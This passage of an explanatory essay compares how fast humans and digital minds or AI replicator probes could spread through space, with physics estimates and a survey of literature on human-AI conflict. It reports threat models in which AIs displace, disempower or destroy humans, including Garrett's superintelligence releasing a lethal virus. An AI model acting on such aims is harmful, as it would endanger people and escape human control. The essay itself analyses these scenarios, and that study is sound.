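# How fast biological and digital minds could spread through space, and what the difference means for conflict

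## The question and the terms it needs

Humans and minds that run as software could both, in principle, spread from Earth to other planets and stars. A human crew needs air, food, water and room during the journey and after it arrives, while a software mind needs power, cooling and spare parts. Most writers who compare the two expect software minds to leave sooner, fly faster and multiply more quickly on arrival, but they draw opposite conclusions from this about whether humans and AI will fight.

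One conclusion is that space has room for both humans and AIs. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans are suited only to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs "will have the entire universe in which to expand". He expected the AIs to leave Earth for good and saw no reason for violence between them and the people who stayed.

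The other conclusion is that the slower side loses everything. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, wrote of societies competing for the resources of the accessible universe: "Those that can sustain the most rapid expansion dominate sooner or later." Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns of a free-for-all in which people keep whatever they can grab and defend. They would then have reason to race to claim resources first, even if they burned much of what they claimed as fuel for more and faster ships. Claiming a place before a rival can reach it is called *pre-emption*. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* treats pre-emption as a planning problem and raises the question of what happens if the competitor is another part of one's own civilisation. Humans and the AIs they had built would be roughly that kind of competitor.

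Tipler has expressed views close to both positions. Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites his 1980 warning that an intelligent self-copying machine might "go into business for itself", and adds that machines drawing on the same resources as humans might come to treat humans as competitors. Since the premise about speed did not change between 1980 and 2015, the disagreement must be about whether the faster side still wants anything the slower side holds, and how much the slower side minds losing places it has not yet reached.

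### Minds, machines and swarms

A *biological mind*, such as an astronaut's, runs on a living brain and needs a body that has to be kept alive. A *digital mind* runs on computing hardware. It may be a software copy of a human brain or an AI, such as one that could run a mine on the Moon with no people nearby. The definition covers digital minds whether or not they feel anything, because how fast they can spread depends on what they can do.

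An *upload* is a digital mind made by copying a particular human brain. In Moravec's early description of the process, a robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and wires the program in alongside it. The patient, awake throughout, presses a button to switch between the clump and the program. If nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the clump and moves to the next, until the whole mind runs on the machine. Nobody has done anything close to this with a human brain. The idea matters here because some digital minds, and so some of the fast travellers, might be people rather than AIs. Tipler thought that any human who wished to join the AIs could do so by uploading.

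A *replicator* is a machine that can build copies of itself, and other things, from local material. The definition goes back to the "universal constructor" in Tipler's *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper. A universal constructor is a machine that can make any device, including itself, given the materials and a program. Tipler observed that a human being is already a universal constructor specialised for the surface of the Earth. Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that a real replicator would more likely be a collection of different machines that can copy the whole collection, so the word "machine" can mislead by suggesting something like a metal bacterium.

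The engineer Robert Freitas designed such a collection in 1979 and 1980, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) summarises the design. A "seed" of 443 tons holds mining robots, chemical and metal processors, fabricators, assemblers, repair and inspection robots, power plants and a central computer. It initially draws 412 megawatts and doubles itself every 53.7 years. Freitas based the mix of materials largely on what American industry consumed in the mid-1970s, assumed that ore processing would improve tenfold, and ignored nanotechnology, so the figures are best read as a worked example. Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* considers replicators that weigh less than a kilogram. Freitas's seed is more than 400,000 times heavier, which suggests how little anyone knows about the size of a replicator.

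A *probe*, in the sense used here, is a replicator together with the rocket, shielding and other equipment that carries it to another star. Freitas's probe has a dry mass of 107,000 tons, about that of an oil supertanker, and carries some 10 million tons of fusion fuel. The seed is less than half of one per cent of the dry mass. (Voyager, a probe in ordinary speech, copies nothing and so falls outside the definition.)

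The last term is *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. One could be built around the Sun with material mined from Mercury. Olaf Stapledon imagined such structures in his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, and the physicist Freeman Dyson took up the idea about two decades later. A swarm would capture far more energy than reaches Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, according to a keynote by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports.

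### The distances

The speed of light, *c*, is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Many studies of interstellar travel treat 0.1*c*, a tenth of the speed of light, as fast but conceivable. For a slow ship, Tipler used 0.0003*c*, or 90 kilometres per second. He thought a chemical rocket of his day could reach that speed by swinging past Jupiter, diving close to the Sun and firing its engine there.

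| Destination | Distance from Earth | Light takes | Ship at 0.1c takes | Present rockets take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | – | about 3 days |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | – | 6 to 9 months |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | 42 years | 14,000 years |
| Width of the galaxy | about 100,000 light years across | 100,000 years | 1 million years | 330 million years |
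| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 25 million years | 8 billion years |

The last three figures in the right-hand column assume Tipler's 0.0003c. None of the interstellar times include time for speeding up, slowing down or stopping on the way. The galaxy row shows the time to travel from one edge to the other.

The third column also gives the *light lag*, the delay that the speed of light imposes on any message or observation. Someone on Earth can almost hold a normal conversation with someone on the Moon. The answer to a question sent to the nearest star would take at least eight and a half years to arrive, and news from the far side of the galaxy would be tens of thousands of years old.

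The table shows a large jump in distance between the Solar System and the stars. Mars at its farthest is about a thousand times as far away as the Moon, and the nearest star, Proxima, is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars at its farthest. A human crew can reach Mars within a small part of a lifetime. Reaching Proxima would take most of a career even at 0.1c, and longer than all of recorded history at the speed of present rockets.

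### Four parts of expansion speed

"Faster" can mean at least four things, and the arguments about peace and war often slide from one to another.

The first is when a group starts, which depends on money, law and engineering at home as much as on rockets. The second is how fast its ships fly. The third is *settlement time*, the time between arriving at a star and sending out the next ships from it. A replicator spends most of this time growing. Freitas's seed takes about 540 years to double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, which is far longer than a flight to Proxima at 0.1c.

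The fourth part is how many places a group can target at once. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) supposed that humanity would eventually send an expedition to each of the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years. If every new colony can do the same, the number of ships grows exponentially at first. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that the limits of physical space eventually slow this growth to cubic or quadratic. The number of stars within reach grows with the volume of a sphere until the sphere is wider than the galaxy is thick, and then with the area of a disc.

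Flight and settlement together fix the *front speed*, the average speed at which the edge of the settled region advances, stops included. If neighbouring stars lie a distance *d* apart, ships fly at speed *v* and settlement time is *s*, then

$$\text{front speed} = \frac{d}{d/v + s}$$

Tipler assumed stars 5 light years apart, ships travelling at 0.05c and 100 years of building at each stop. Each flight also takes 100 years, so the front advances 5 light years every 200 years, or 0.025c, half the speed of the ships. Once flights are much shorter than the building time, faster ships barely speed up the front.

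A group can therefore lead on one part and trail on another. Suppose that two groups set out on the same day along a line of stars 5 light years apart. The first flies at 0.1c but needs 400 years at each star before it can send new ships. The second flies at only 0.05c but needs 50 years. The first group reaches the nearest star after 50 years, when the second is halfway there. But the second group reaches the next star in year 250, and the first only in year 500. A hundred light years out, the second group arrives after about 2,950 years and the first after about 8,600. These numbers are invented, but for any two groups that differ in this way, which one is faster depends on how far away the destination is.

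### Where the comparison came from

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine able to copy itself is possible in theory. Writers often credit him with the idea of self-copying spacecraft too, and such craft are still called "von Neumann probes". Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that he ever discussed such machines in connection with interstellar travel. They credit Michael Arbib with first proposing these spacecraft in the scientific literature, in 1974. In the same passage, Arbib asked what would happen if they began to mutate.

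Most of the early calculations were made to answer a different question, which was why nobody has seen any aliens. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a civilisation with ships at 0.1c could traverse most of the galaxy within 650,000 years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of 10 billion years. Since no aliens are here, he concluded, there are probably none. Hart's travellers were mainly living colonists, though later summaries sometimes describe them as machines. He discussed suspended animation, very long lifespans and ships on which generations would live and die, and mentioned robots only in passing, as crew for ships carrying frozen embryos.

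Machines became prominent in the debate with Tipler, who published a long paper in 1980 and, as Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, explained, a précis in *Physics Today* in 1981. The biologist Leonard Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, wrote that Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonists with machines to avoid the humanoids' fragility and the cost of supporting them. The change also removed most of the expense, because a civilisation needs to pay only for the first few probes, whose descendants build the rest from unused material. Tipler put the price at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme, and estimated that probes using the rockets of his day could explore the galaxy in under 300 million years. He thought humanity could not start immediately because its computers were not yet good enough.

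His paper describes a way for biological minds to spread as fast as machines, which later comparisons tend to leave out. A replicator could carry the genetic description of a human being, build a habitat at its destination, synthesise a fertilised egg, bring it to term in an artificial womb and have robots raise the child. No living person would make the trip. This would require several technologies that do not exist, but it means that the gap in speed between biological and digital minds is widest when living adults travel in person.

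Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that advanced civilisations might avoid self-copying probes because unchecked copying could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls this objection important. It applies to AI as much as to aliens, since a group that can expand quickly may choose not to. Hart had already pointed out that such explanations work only if every civilisation holds back at every stage of its history, since a single exception is enough to fill the galaxy.

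Moravec had meanwhile compared humans and machines directly, with no aliens involved. He wrote in 1978 that people in space need massive machinery to imitate Earth, while small spacecraft travel unprotected through vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. Apollo had put people on the Moon for $40 billion, and Viking had landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Machines with human intelligence, he argued, would have an "overwhelming edge" in space industry. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) added that for a civilisation made of software, exploring and settling become a single step, because the probe that scouts a star already carries the settlers.

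The best-known recent version of the idea is Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). His digital people are mostly uploads, and he thinks settling space could be much easier for them than for biological humans because they can live anywhere computers can run, and the galaxy has abundant raw materials, energy and room for computers. He compares how well the two kinds of mind suit space but gives no launch dates or travel times. He also assumes that digital people can do most of what humans do, including act on the physical world, which would require capable robots.

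### Conflict, and losing without a fight

*Conflict* here means a fight for control or resources that at least one side, possibly the humans, could start deliberately. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, models relations between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. In its models, each side's default strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. Doing so counts as conflict here, whether by firing missiles or by switching off AIs in a data centre.

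Displacement happens when one side loses its place because another uses the same resources, without anyone deciding to fight. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, opens with a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi believes the Neanderthals disappeared in much the same way, though archaeologists still argue about that. On Earth, the contested resource might be sunlit land, which humans want for crops and AIs would want for solar panels, so people could be "paneled out" without a war.

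Bardi expects a milder outcome, in which AIs find better sunlight in space and leave humans the temperate and polar regions. But the humans in his scenario live among exhausted mines, with less technology and a smaller population, and never settle space. This counts as peace under the definition above, but it is much less than most people would hope for from "room for everyone". Showing only that AI would have no reason to attack does not rule out this outcome.

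Displacement can turn into conflict when the losing side expects it. If AI miners take an asteroid that a human company had hoped to reach in twenty years, the company has lost something, but nobody has fought. If the company's government then shoots at the next mining ship, the humans have started a conflict. Pre-emption counts as conflict if one side destroys a rival's ship on its way to an empty world, but not if it only lands there first.

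## What biological and digital travellers must carry

A traveller must carry everything it needs until it can use local material, and every extra tonne requires more fuel. This is the main physical reason to expect digital minds to fly faster than people. The size of their advantage depends on how light a digital traveller could be.

### From payload to speed

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out the load for an extreme project, sending replicators to every galaxy that a ship could still reach. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, throws each probe out at full speed, drawing its power from a Dyson swarm made out of the planet Mercury. The probe then needs fuel only to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

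$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket has to shed, *m*₀ is the mass of the whole probe before it brakes, and *m*₁ is the mass of the replicator, which is all that remains at the end. The specific impulse, *I*sp, measures how much push the engine gets from each kilogram of fuel. In these units it equals the exhaust speed, so *I*sp/*c* is the exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. ln is the natural logarithm, and tanh never exceeds 1, so Δ*v* stays below the speed of light.

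The exhaust speed *I*sp, as a fraction of the speed of light *c*, is √(2η − η²), where η is the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, converts 0.375 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg reduce this by a twentieth because 5 per cent of the rocket is engine and structure, which gives an *I*sp/*c* of 0.0843. Their values for antimatter and uranium fission are 0.567 and 0.0397. The launch masses for a 30-gram replicator are as follows.

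| Speed to shed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8c | 0.21 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg |

The last entry is about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each engine with a feasible speed: fission with 0.5c, fusion with 0.8c and antimatter with 0.99c.

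They also point out that a spaceship with human couples, life support and an onboard factory is already a replicator, since the people reproduce and the factory copies everything else. Such a ship would weigh thousands of tonnes. Take 5,000 tonnes as an example and give it the fusion engine. Turned round, the equation reads

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{I_{sp}/c}\right)$$

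For 0.5c the exponent is 0.549 divided by 0.0843, or about 6.5, and the launch mass is about 670 times the payload. The 30-gram replicator becomes a probe of 20 kilograms, and the crewed ship becomes one of 3.4 million tonnes. For 0.1c the factor is only about 3.3, and the crewed ship needs 16,000 tonnes. (If the ship has no launcher and must use its own rocket to speed up as well, both factors have to be squared, to about 450,000 and 11.)

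The factor is the same for a gram as for a thousand tonnes, so the equation allows a crew to travel fast. The difficulty is the energy a heavy ship needs. Humanity uses roughly 600 exajoules a year. The 20-kilogram probe moving at 0.5c carries about four hours' worth of that, and the crewed ship nearly 80,000 years' worth. At 0.1c the crewed ship carries about 12 years' worth, which is still enormous but imaginable for a larger economy. This energy requirement pushes biological crews towards slow flight.

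The incentive to send machines rather than people weakens as energy becomes plentiful. With the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a complete Dyson swarm could launch the 3.4-million-tonne ship with less than a second of its output. But the same energy would launch about 170 million of the 30-gram replicators. A society with that much energy could send people fast, but it could still send far more machines.

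These fusion figures are probably optimistic for both biological and digital travellers. Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s for an uncrewed fusion starship, is more detailed and less optimistic. According to *Xenology*, the ship weighs 54,000 tons at launch, including 50,000 tons of propellant, and flies at about 0.12c. Its launch mass is more than 13 times its mass without propellant, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's engine would need a ratio of about 4 for the same change in speed. The Daedalus ratio covers only acceleration, because the ship was meant to fly past its target without stopping. With an engine of roughly that quality, braking from 0.5c would require a ratio of well over 100,000, so a heavy ship would have even more reason to go slowly.

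### Is 30 grams believable?

Armstrong and Sandberg base the 30-gram estimate on examples from nature, not on a detailed design. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and the smallest acorns, at about one gram, grow into trees that make more acorns. An asteroid is a harsher place than a forest, so they allow 30 grams for the whole replicator, including the AI and its manipulator arms. Storing the AI and its instructions would take only a few grams even at the density of DNA. The weak point is the comparison with the acorn, which grows in a world that supplies air, water and soil full of microbes, and does not have to produce a computer or a rocket engine.

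Their upper bound of 500 tonnes is the mass of Freitas's seed, described above, rounded up. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, puts the time between generations of probes at about 1,000 years. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, goes through the equipment and finds several parts that a modern designer could merge or leave out. 3D printing would combine much of the fabrication and assembly, and making parts only as needed would eliminate the warehouse. A probe that flew without propellant could also leave out the tankers and the floating plants that collect fuel from a giant planet's atmosphere. So 500 tonnes looks safe as an upper bound for a machine of this kind, although nobody has built one of any size.

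Shielding is a more serious problem for the 30-gram figure than the acorn is. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) notes that even an extremely miniaturised probe has a minimum payload mass, because it needs protection from dust and cosmic rays. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the shield out and send spares. They assume that a probe can survive an impact as strong as a grenade blast, which at 0.99c means a speck of dust weighing about one and a half billionths of a gram. The number of probes to launch so that one arrives is

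$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area the probe presents to the dust ahead, and ρ the density of dangerous specks. With an area of one square centimetre, *R* is about 31 for the farthest galaxies at 0.99c, and they round this up to 40.

The answer is extremely sensitive to the probe's frontal area. Two square centimetres instead of one would raise it from 31 to about 940. A 15-tonne fusion probe with a front of one square centimetre would also have to be about 19 kilometres long, even if it were as dense as iron. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that no working rocket would be that thin and suppose that the probe could fold itself up while coasting, which seems difficult for a 15-tonne rocket.

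A more cautious design for flight between galaxies might put a payload of about one tonne behind 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and supporting equipment. Over billions of years, a probe would have to detect and avoid larger dust grains, deflect smaller ones, replace its own worn parts, and correct its course towards a galaxy whose position was only roughly predictable at launch. The arriving load would be several hundred thousand to nearly two million times heavier than 30 grams, unless the probe dropped its shield before braking. A flight to a nearby star is far shorter and might need much less shielding and equipment, but probably still some.

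A digital mind also needs hardware to run on. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) put the human brain's processing power at 10²⁰ operations per second. They estimated that in the 2050s a probe with a computer that powerful would weigh 260 tonnes: 40 for the computer, 100 for the solar cells, 100 for the radiators and 20 for everything else. The probe would need radiators because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it or by ejecting material.

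Hein and Baxter estimate that carrying one human between the stars would take about 100 tonnes. On their figures, an early digital traveller could be heavier than a human one, and the two would weigh the same at some point between 2050 and 2060. If the trend in computing continued to 2090, the digital payload would fall to about a kilogram. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) notes that builders might keep postponing the launch because next year's payload would be lighter. The trend may well end before 2090, but the human brain runs on about 25 watts, so physics does not require hundreds of tonnes for one mind.

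Each additional human adds to the load, while additional digital minds can travel as stored data, which adds very little mass. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in a brain. They calculate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could store the population of Britain. That is a theoretical limit, but at the density of DNA a gram would still hold about a million people. These people could stay in storage until machines at the destination had built enough computers to run them.

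The table below applies the fusion equation to each of these loads. The last column assumes that everyone has 20,000 tonnes of launch mass available and a launcher at home.

| What arrives | Mass on arrival | Launch mass to brake from 0.5c | Fastest speed from which 20,000 tonnes can brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator | 30 g | 20 kg | 0.94c |
| One-tonne payload that keeps 50 tonnes of shielding and support | 51 tonnes | 34,000 tonnes | 0.46c |
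| Hein and Baxter's AI probe | 260 tonnes | 175,000 tonnes | 0.35c |
| Replicator at the upper bound | 500 tonnes | 340,000 tonnes | 0.30c |
| Crewed ship with a factory | 5,000 tonnes | 3.4 million tonnes | 0.12c |

The mass of a digital traveller is uncertain by a factor of about 17 million, but its top speed varies only from 0.30c to 0.94c because speed depends on the logarithm of mass. Across this range, it is 2.5 to 8 times as fast as the crewed ship. The claim that digital minds can fly faster therefore holds even without the 30-gram estimate, but the claim that they can fly at nearly the speed of light requires either that estimate or a better engine.

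Some ships might brake without fuel by using a large magnetic field to drag against the thin gas between the stars. This would also help ships with crews, but Armstrong and Sandberg think such methods would be easier with a light payload.

### What a living crew adds

Five thousand tonnes may be too little for a crew that has to arrive healthy and start a colony. Designs for *world ships*, which carry whole communities for centuries, are much larger. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares several. One of the smaller designs, a stack of ring-shaped habitats for 100,000 people, has a dry mass of 10 million tonnes and carries 50 million tonnes of propellant. It would travel at 0.01c and take 420 years to reach Proxima. The largest, a floating ocean world for 250,000 people, has a dry mass of 2.2 trillion tonnes and would travel at 0.005c.

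Part of this bulk is a choice, because the designers of the ocean ship wanted its passengers to live as people do in thinly settled parts of the Earth. But slow flight and heavy ships also reinforce each other. A longer trip needs more people to keep the population healthy and pass on every necessary skill, and more people need a heavier ship. Estimates of the minimum population differ widely. Using simulations, Frédéric Marin and colleagues found that fewer than a hundred people could be enough if they followed strict rules about who has children with whom. Cameron Smith, allowing for accidents and epidemics, estimated tens of thousands. *World ships*, which both men helped write, settles on self-sufficient villages of about 1,000 people, several to a ship.

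The crew also has to live for decades or centuries on recycled air, water and food. Marin's group calculated that 500 people eating a normal mixed diet would need 0.45 square kilometres of farmland, or about 900 square metres each. Nobody has kept a crew alive this way for anywhere near long enough. In Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, eight people spent two years from 1991 growing most of their food, but the oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14 and the operators had to pump more in. A Chinese team did better in 2017 and 2018, when groups of four volunteers took turns living in a sealed laboratory in Beijing for 370 days and recycled about 98 per cent of their material. The International Space Station now recovers about 98 per cent of its water, though its food still comes from Earth. Supply ships can replace the station's losses every few months, but the crew on a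 42-year flight would have to carry enough to replace theirs.

Radiation shielding adds a lot of mass. A world ship would need the equivalent of three feet of concrete all round to stop cosmic rays, according to *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020). That much concrete around a cabin only 20 metres across would weigh about 2,700 tonnes. In the stacked-ring design, shielding makes up more than 90 per cent of the mass. The designers have considered saving weight by wrapping the habitat in the ship's braking fuel, which would act as a shield until the engine burned it in the last years of the trip.

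Speed makes the problem worse. At 0.1c, each hydrogen nucleus in the ship's path hits with an energy of about 5 million electronvolts, and a thin sheet of metal will stop it. At 0.5c, the energy is about 145 million electronvolts, and the nucleus can pass through more than ten centimetres of water.

Hibernation might reduce some of these requirements. A hibernating passenger needs less food and space, and does not have to be replaced by descendants during the voyage. Hein and colleagues report that the longest relevant suspension of life so far lasted less than an hour, and they expect that hibernating passengers would have to wake at intervals. Much longer human lifespans would reduce the number of generations on board, but not the farmland needed to feed the crew.

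Acceleration also limits any crew that uses a fixed launcher. A launcher that accelerates a ship to 0.5c at one *g* (Earth's gravity) would have to be about 9,500 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 10,000 *g*, it would be about as long as that distance. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 *g*, but only for a tiny fraction of a second, whereas this launch would last half an hour. The limit matters less for a ship driven by a beam, because the beam can push it gently over a long distance without a track.

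Finally, the ship needs constant repair. Hein and colleagues cite a model in which a world ship with a 99.99 per cent chance of working throughout the trip has to replace three components every second. With an 85 per cent chance, it has to replace one every 20 seconds. They conclude that no human crew could keep up and that the ship would need a sophisticated AI. They also expect that no economy could afford a world ship before about 2300, and that by then there would probably be another way to travel. A civilisation able to send 100,000 people to another star could very likely have sent machines first.

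### What wears out in a machine

Digital minds do not need farmland, but they still need repairs and protection from radiation. Cosmic rays can destroy circuits, and Hein and Baxter list protecting the AI during the cruise as a neglected problem. Their proposed probe switches the AI off between stars, mainly because there is no sunlight there to power it, and this might also prevent some of the damage. Some hardware must stay on to steer the probe and wake the rest. Unlike a body, a machine can keep several copies of its memory and correct each one against the others, but the copies help only if some working hardware survives to read them.

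Current electronics can last for decades. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still sending back data more than 45 years later, about as long as a flight to Proxima at 0.1c. When a memory chip failed in 2023 and garbled the data, engineers on Earth took about five months to find the fault and move the affected code. Near Proxima, the signal delay would make such repairs far slower. Making a probe last until it reaches the nearest stars therefore looks like an engineering problem at the limit of what engineers have experience with. A probe to another galaxy would need parts that last for millions or billions of years, or the ability to make new ones in flight, and we are mostly assuming that either is possible.

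### How long the trip feels

Digital minds may run faster than brains, depending on their hardware, which would make delays feel longer to them. A flight to Proxima at 0.5c takes 8.4 years as measured from Earth, or about 7.3 years by the ship's clocks. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience the trip as about 7,300 years. A signal to the Moon and back takes 2.6 seconds, which would feel to the same mind like 43 minutes, about as long as a person on Earth waits for a reply from Mars at its farthest.

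This might make fast minds less willing to spread. Suppose a mind values a benefit 1 per cent less for every year it must live through first. A human would value something 8.4 years away at about 92 per cent of what it is worth today. A fast mind that experienced the same wait as 8,400 years would value it at practically nothing. A society of such minds might see no point in travelling to the stars and consider even the Moon remote. It might prefer to gather around one source of power, where its members could talk without long delays.

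The long wait that fast minds would experience could keep most of them at home without stopping a few probes from leaving. A digital mind can pause or run slowly during the trip and arrive having experienced only an afternoon, and most designs switch the traveller off in flight anyway. Those who stay at home have to wait, but they could slow down too, and an AI need not share the human preference for having things soon. Fast minds also use more power and produce more heat than slow ones on the same hardware, so they might run short of room near home early. Hart's objection to such explanations applies here too, since a single patient group would be enough to start the expansion.

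### Frozen embryos

The figures for crews assume living adults. Humans could also travel in other forms, some of which weigh almost nothing.

A simpler alternative to Tipler's proposal to grow people at the destination from genetic data is to send frozen embryos. Nobody aboard grows old, so the ship can be small, slow or both, and *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck* presents this as a way to ease the problems of speed and vehicle mass. Edwards, in *Embryo endgames*, would replace adult crews on interstellar missions entirely with embryos and androids. In Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probe* (2014), the whole probe weighs one kilogram, and embryos come at "millions per gram", not counting the freezer and shielding.

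Hein and colleagues rank kinds of starship from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and they give ships carrying embryos the same score as ships carrying emulated minds on mass, trip time and energy. The rankings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the gap in flight speed between biological and digital travellers could nearly disappear.

Freezing is the most advanced part of the plan. Healthy babies have been born from embryos frozen for more than 30 years, not far short of a 42-year flight, though those embryos were stored on Earth, shielded from most cosmic rays. Artificial wombs are much less developed. Researchers have kept premature lambs alive in them for about four weeks, but nobody is known to have grown a mammal from fertilised egg to birth in one.

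If the ship carries no adults, machines have to raise the children. Hein and Baxter doubt earlier writers' suggestion that androids with good language skills would be enough, because nobody fully understands what children get from the people around them. They mention the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that infants left without any adults would develop abnormally and the group would die out. The ship would also have to supply the microbes that human bodies depend on.

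Most of the remaining gap is time after arrival. The machines must build a habitat before the first birth, and the first settlers need about 20 years to grow up, while digital minds can start work as soon as there is a computer to run them. Those 20 years hardly matter if industry at the destination grows as slowly as Freitas's seed, but childhood becomes the slowest step if industry doubles every few months. The plan also works only if humans already have machines good enough to bring up a child, and trust them to do it light years from any supervision.

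### People sent as signals

Once a receiver and a computer exist at the destination, an upload can travel there as data at the speed of light, without a ship. Hein and Baxter describe an AI that moves between probes around different stars in this way. The trip to Proxima would take 4.2 years.

A ship has to deliver the first receiver, so ship speed still limits how fast the frontier advances. The link also needs a high data rate. If a brain takes 100 terabytes to store, sending one person would take about nine days at one gigabit per second, or 25 years at one megabit per second. Voyager 1, still in the Sun's neighbourhood, sends 160 bits per second, and sending one mind at that rate would take about 158,000 years. An interstellar link would need far larger transmitters and receivers than any that exist.

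Uploading completely closes the speed gap between humans and AI, but only for people willing to do it. Those who doubt that a copy of their brain would be them may see no benefit in the copy arriving early.

Biological humans can use part of the same method. A genome takes up about a gigabyte, roughly 100,000 times less than a mind, and Hein and Baxter suggest sending one to a machine that would print the DNA and put it into a stem cell carried from Earth. A machine that makes genetic material from data already exists in an early form. The child would have no memories of Earth and would need the same robot parents as a child from a frozen embryo.

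### Machines first, people later

Humans could also send replicators ahead. Hein and Baxter call such a machine a Founder probe. It would mine local material, build a habitat and perhaps begin to change a planet before anyone arrived. The people could then travel without a factory and most of what they would otherwise have needed to start a colony.

If the machines also built a station that could slow incoming ships with a beam, the crew's ship would need no fuel for braking. The factor of 670 would fall to 1, so the 5,000-tonne ship could travel at 0.5c with no extra launch mass. It would still need life support and shielding for the years of the journey.

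Suppose replicators leave for Proxima at 0.5c and spend 50 years building there. They arrive after 8.4 years and finish in year 58, and the news reaches Earth in year 63. A crew that waited for this news before leaving would arrive in year 71 at 0.5c, or in year 105 at 0.1c. Humans would therefore arrive 60 to 100 years after the machines. A crew willing to trust the schedule could save some of that time by leaving before the news arrived.

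A human government might take possession of a place as soon as an independent AI could, since their replicators could arrive on the same day. But Hein and Baxter think building something as complicated as a space colony would take a broad range of abilities at or above human level. So the government would in practice be sending digital minds to act for it, and its claim would depend on whether they were still willing to hand the place over several decades later.

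## Who could start first in the Solar System

Most of the journeys described so far need more energy than anyone on Earth can spare, so a civilisation would probably have to build industry around its own star before it could send many ships to other stars. The astronomer Michael Garrett suspects that biological minds rarely get through this stage, because their AI develops faster than their spaceflight.

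### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) tries to explain why astronomers have found no signs of alien technology. One common answer is a "great filter", a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past. Garrett proposes that the filter is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His argument has five premises.

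1. Technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the galaxy, and they all develop AI early.
2. AI improves quickly. Progress depends mainly on computation and data, and AI can improve itself with few physical constraints, so superintelligence could arrive within a few decades.
3. Settling other planets is slow. Settlers need energy, better materials and protection from a harsh environment, and they face unsolved problems of health, behaviour and government. A self-sustaining settlement may take many decades, or possibly centuries.
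4. A civilisation therefore meets superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone.
5. The disaster nearly always happens. Rival groups might hand military decisions to AI and stumble into a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus.

Garrett doubts that regulation will keep up with AI. He also doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because an AI would gain little from being attached to a body.

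He concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years. He then puts this figure into the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_t \, L$$

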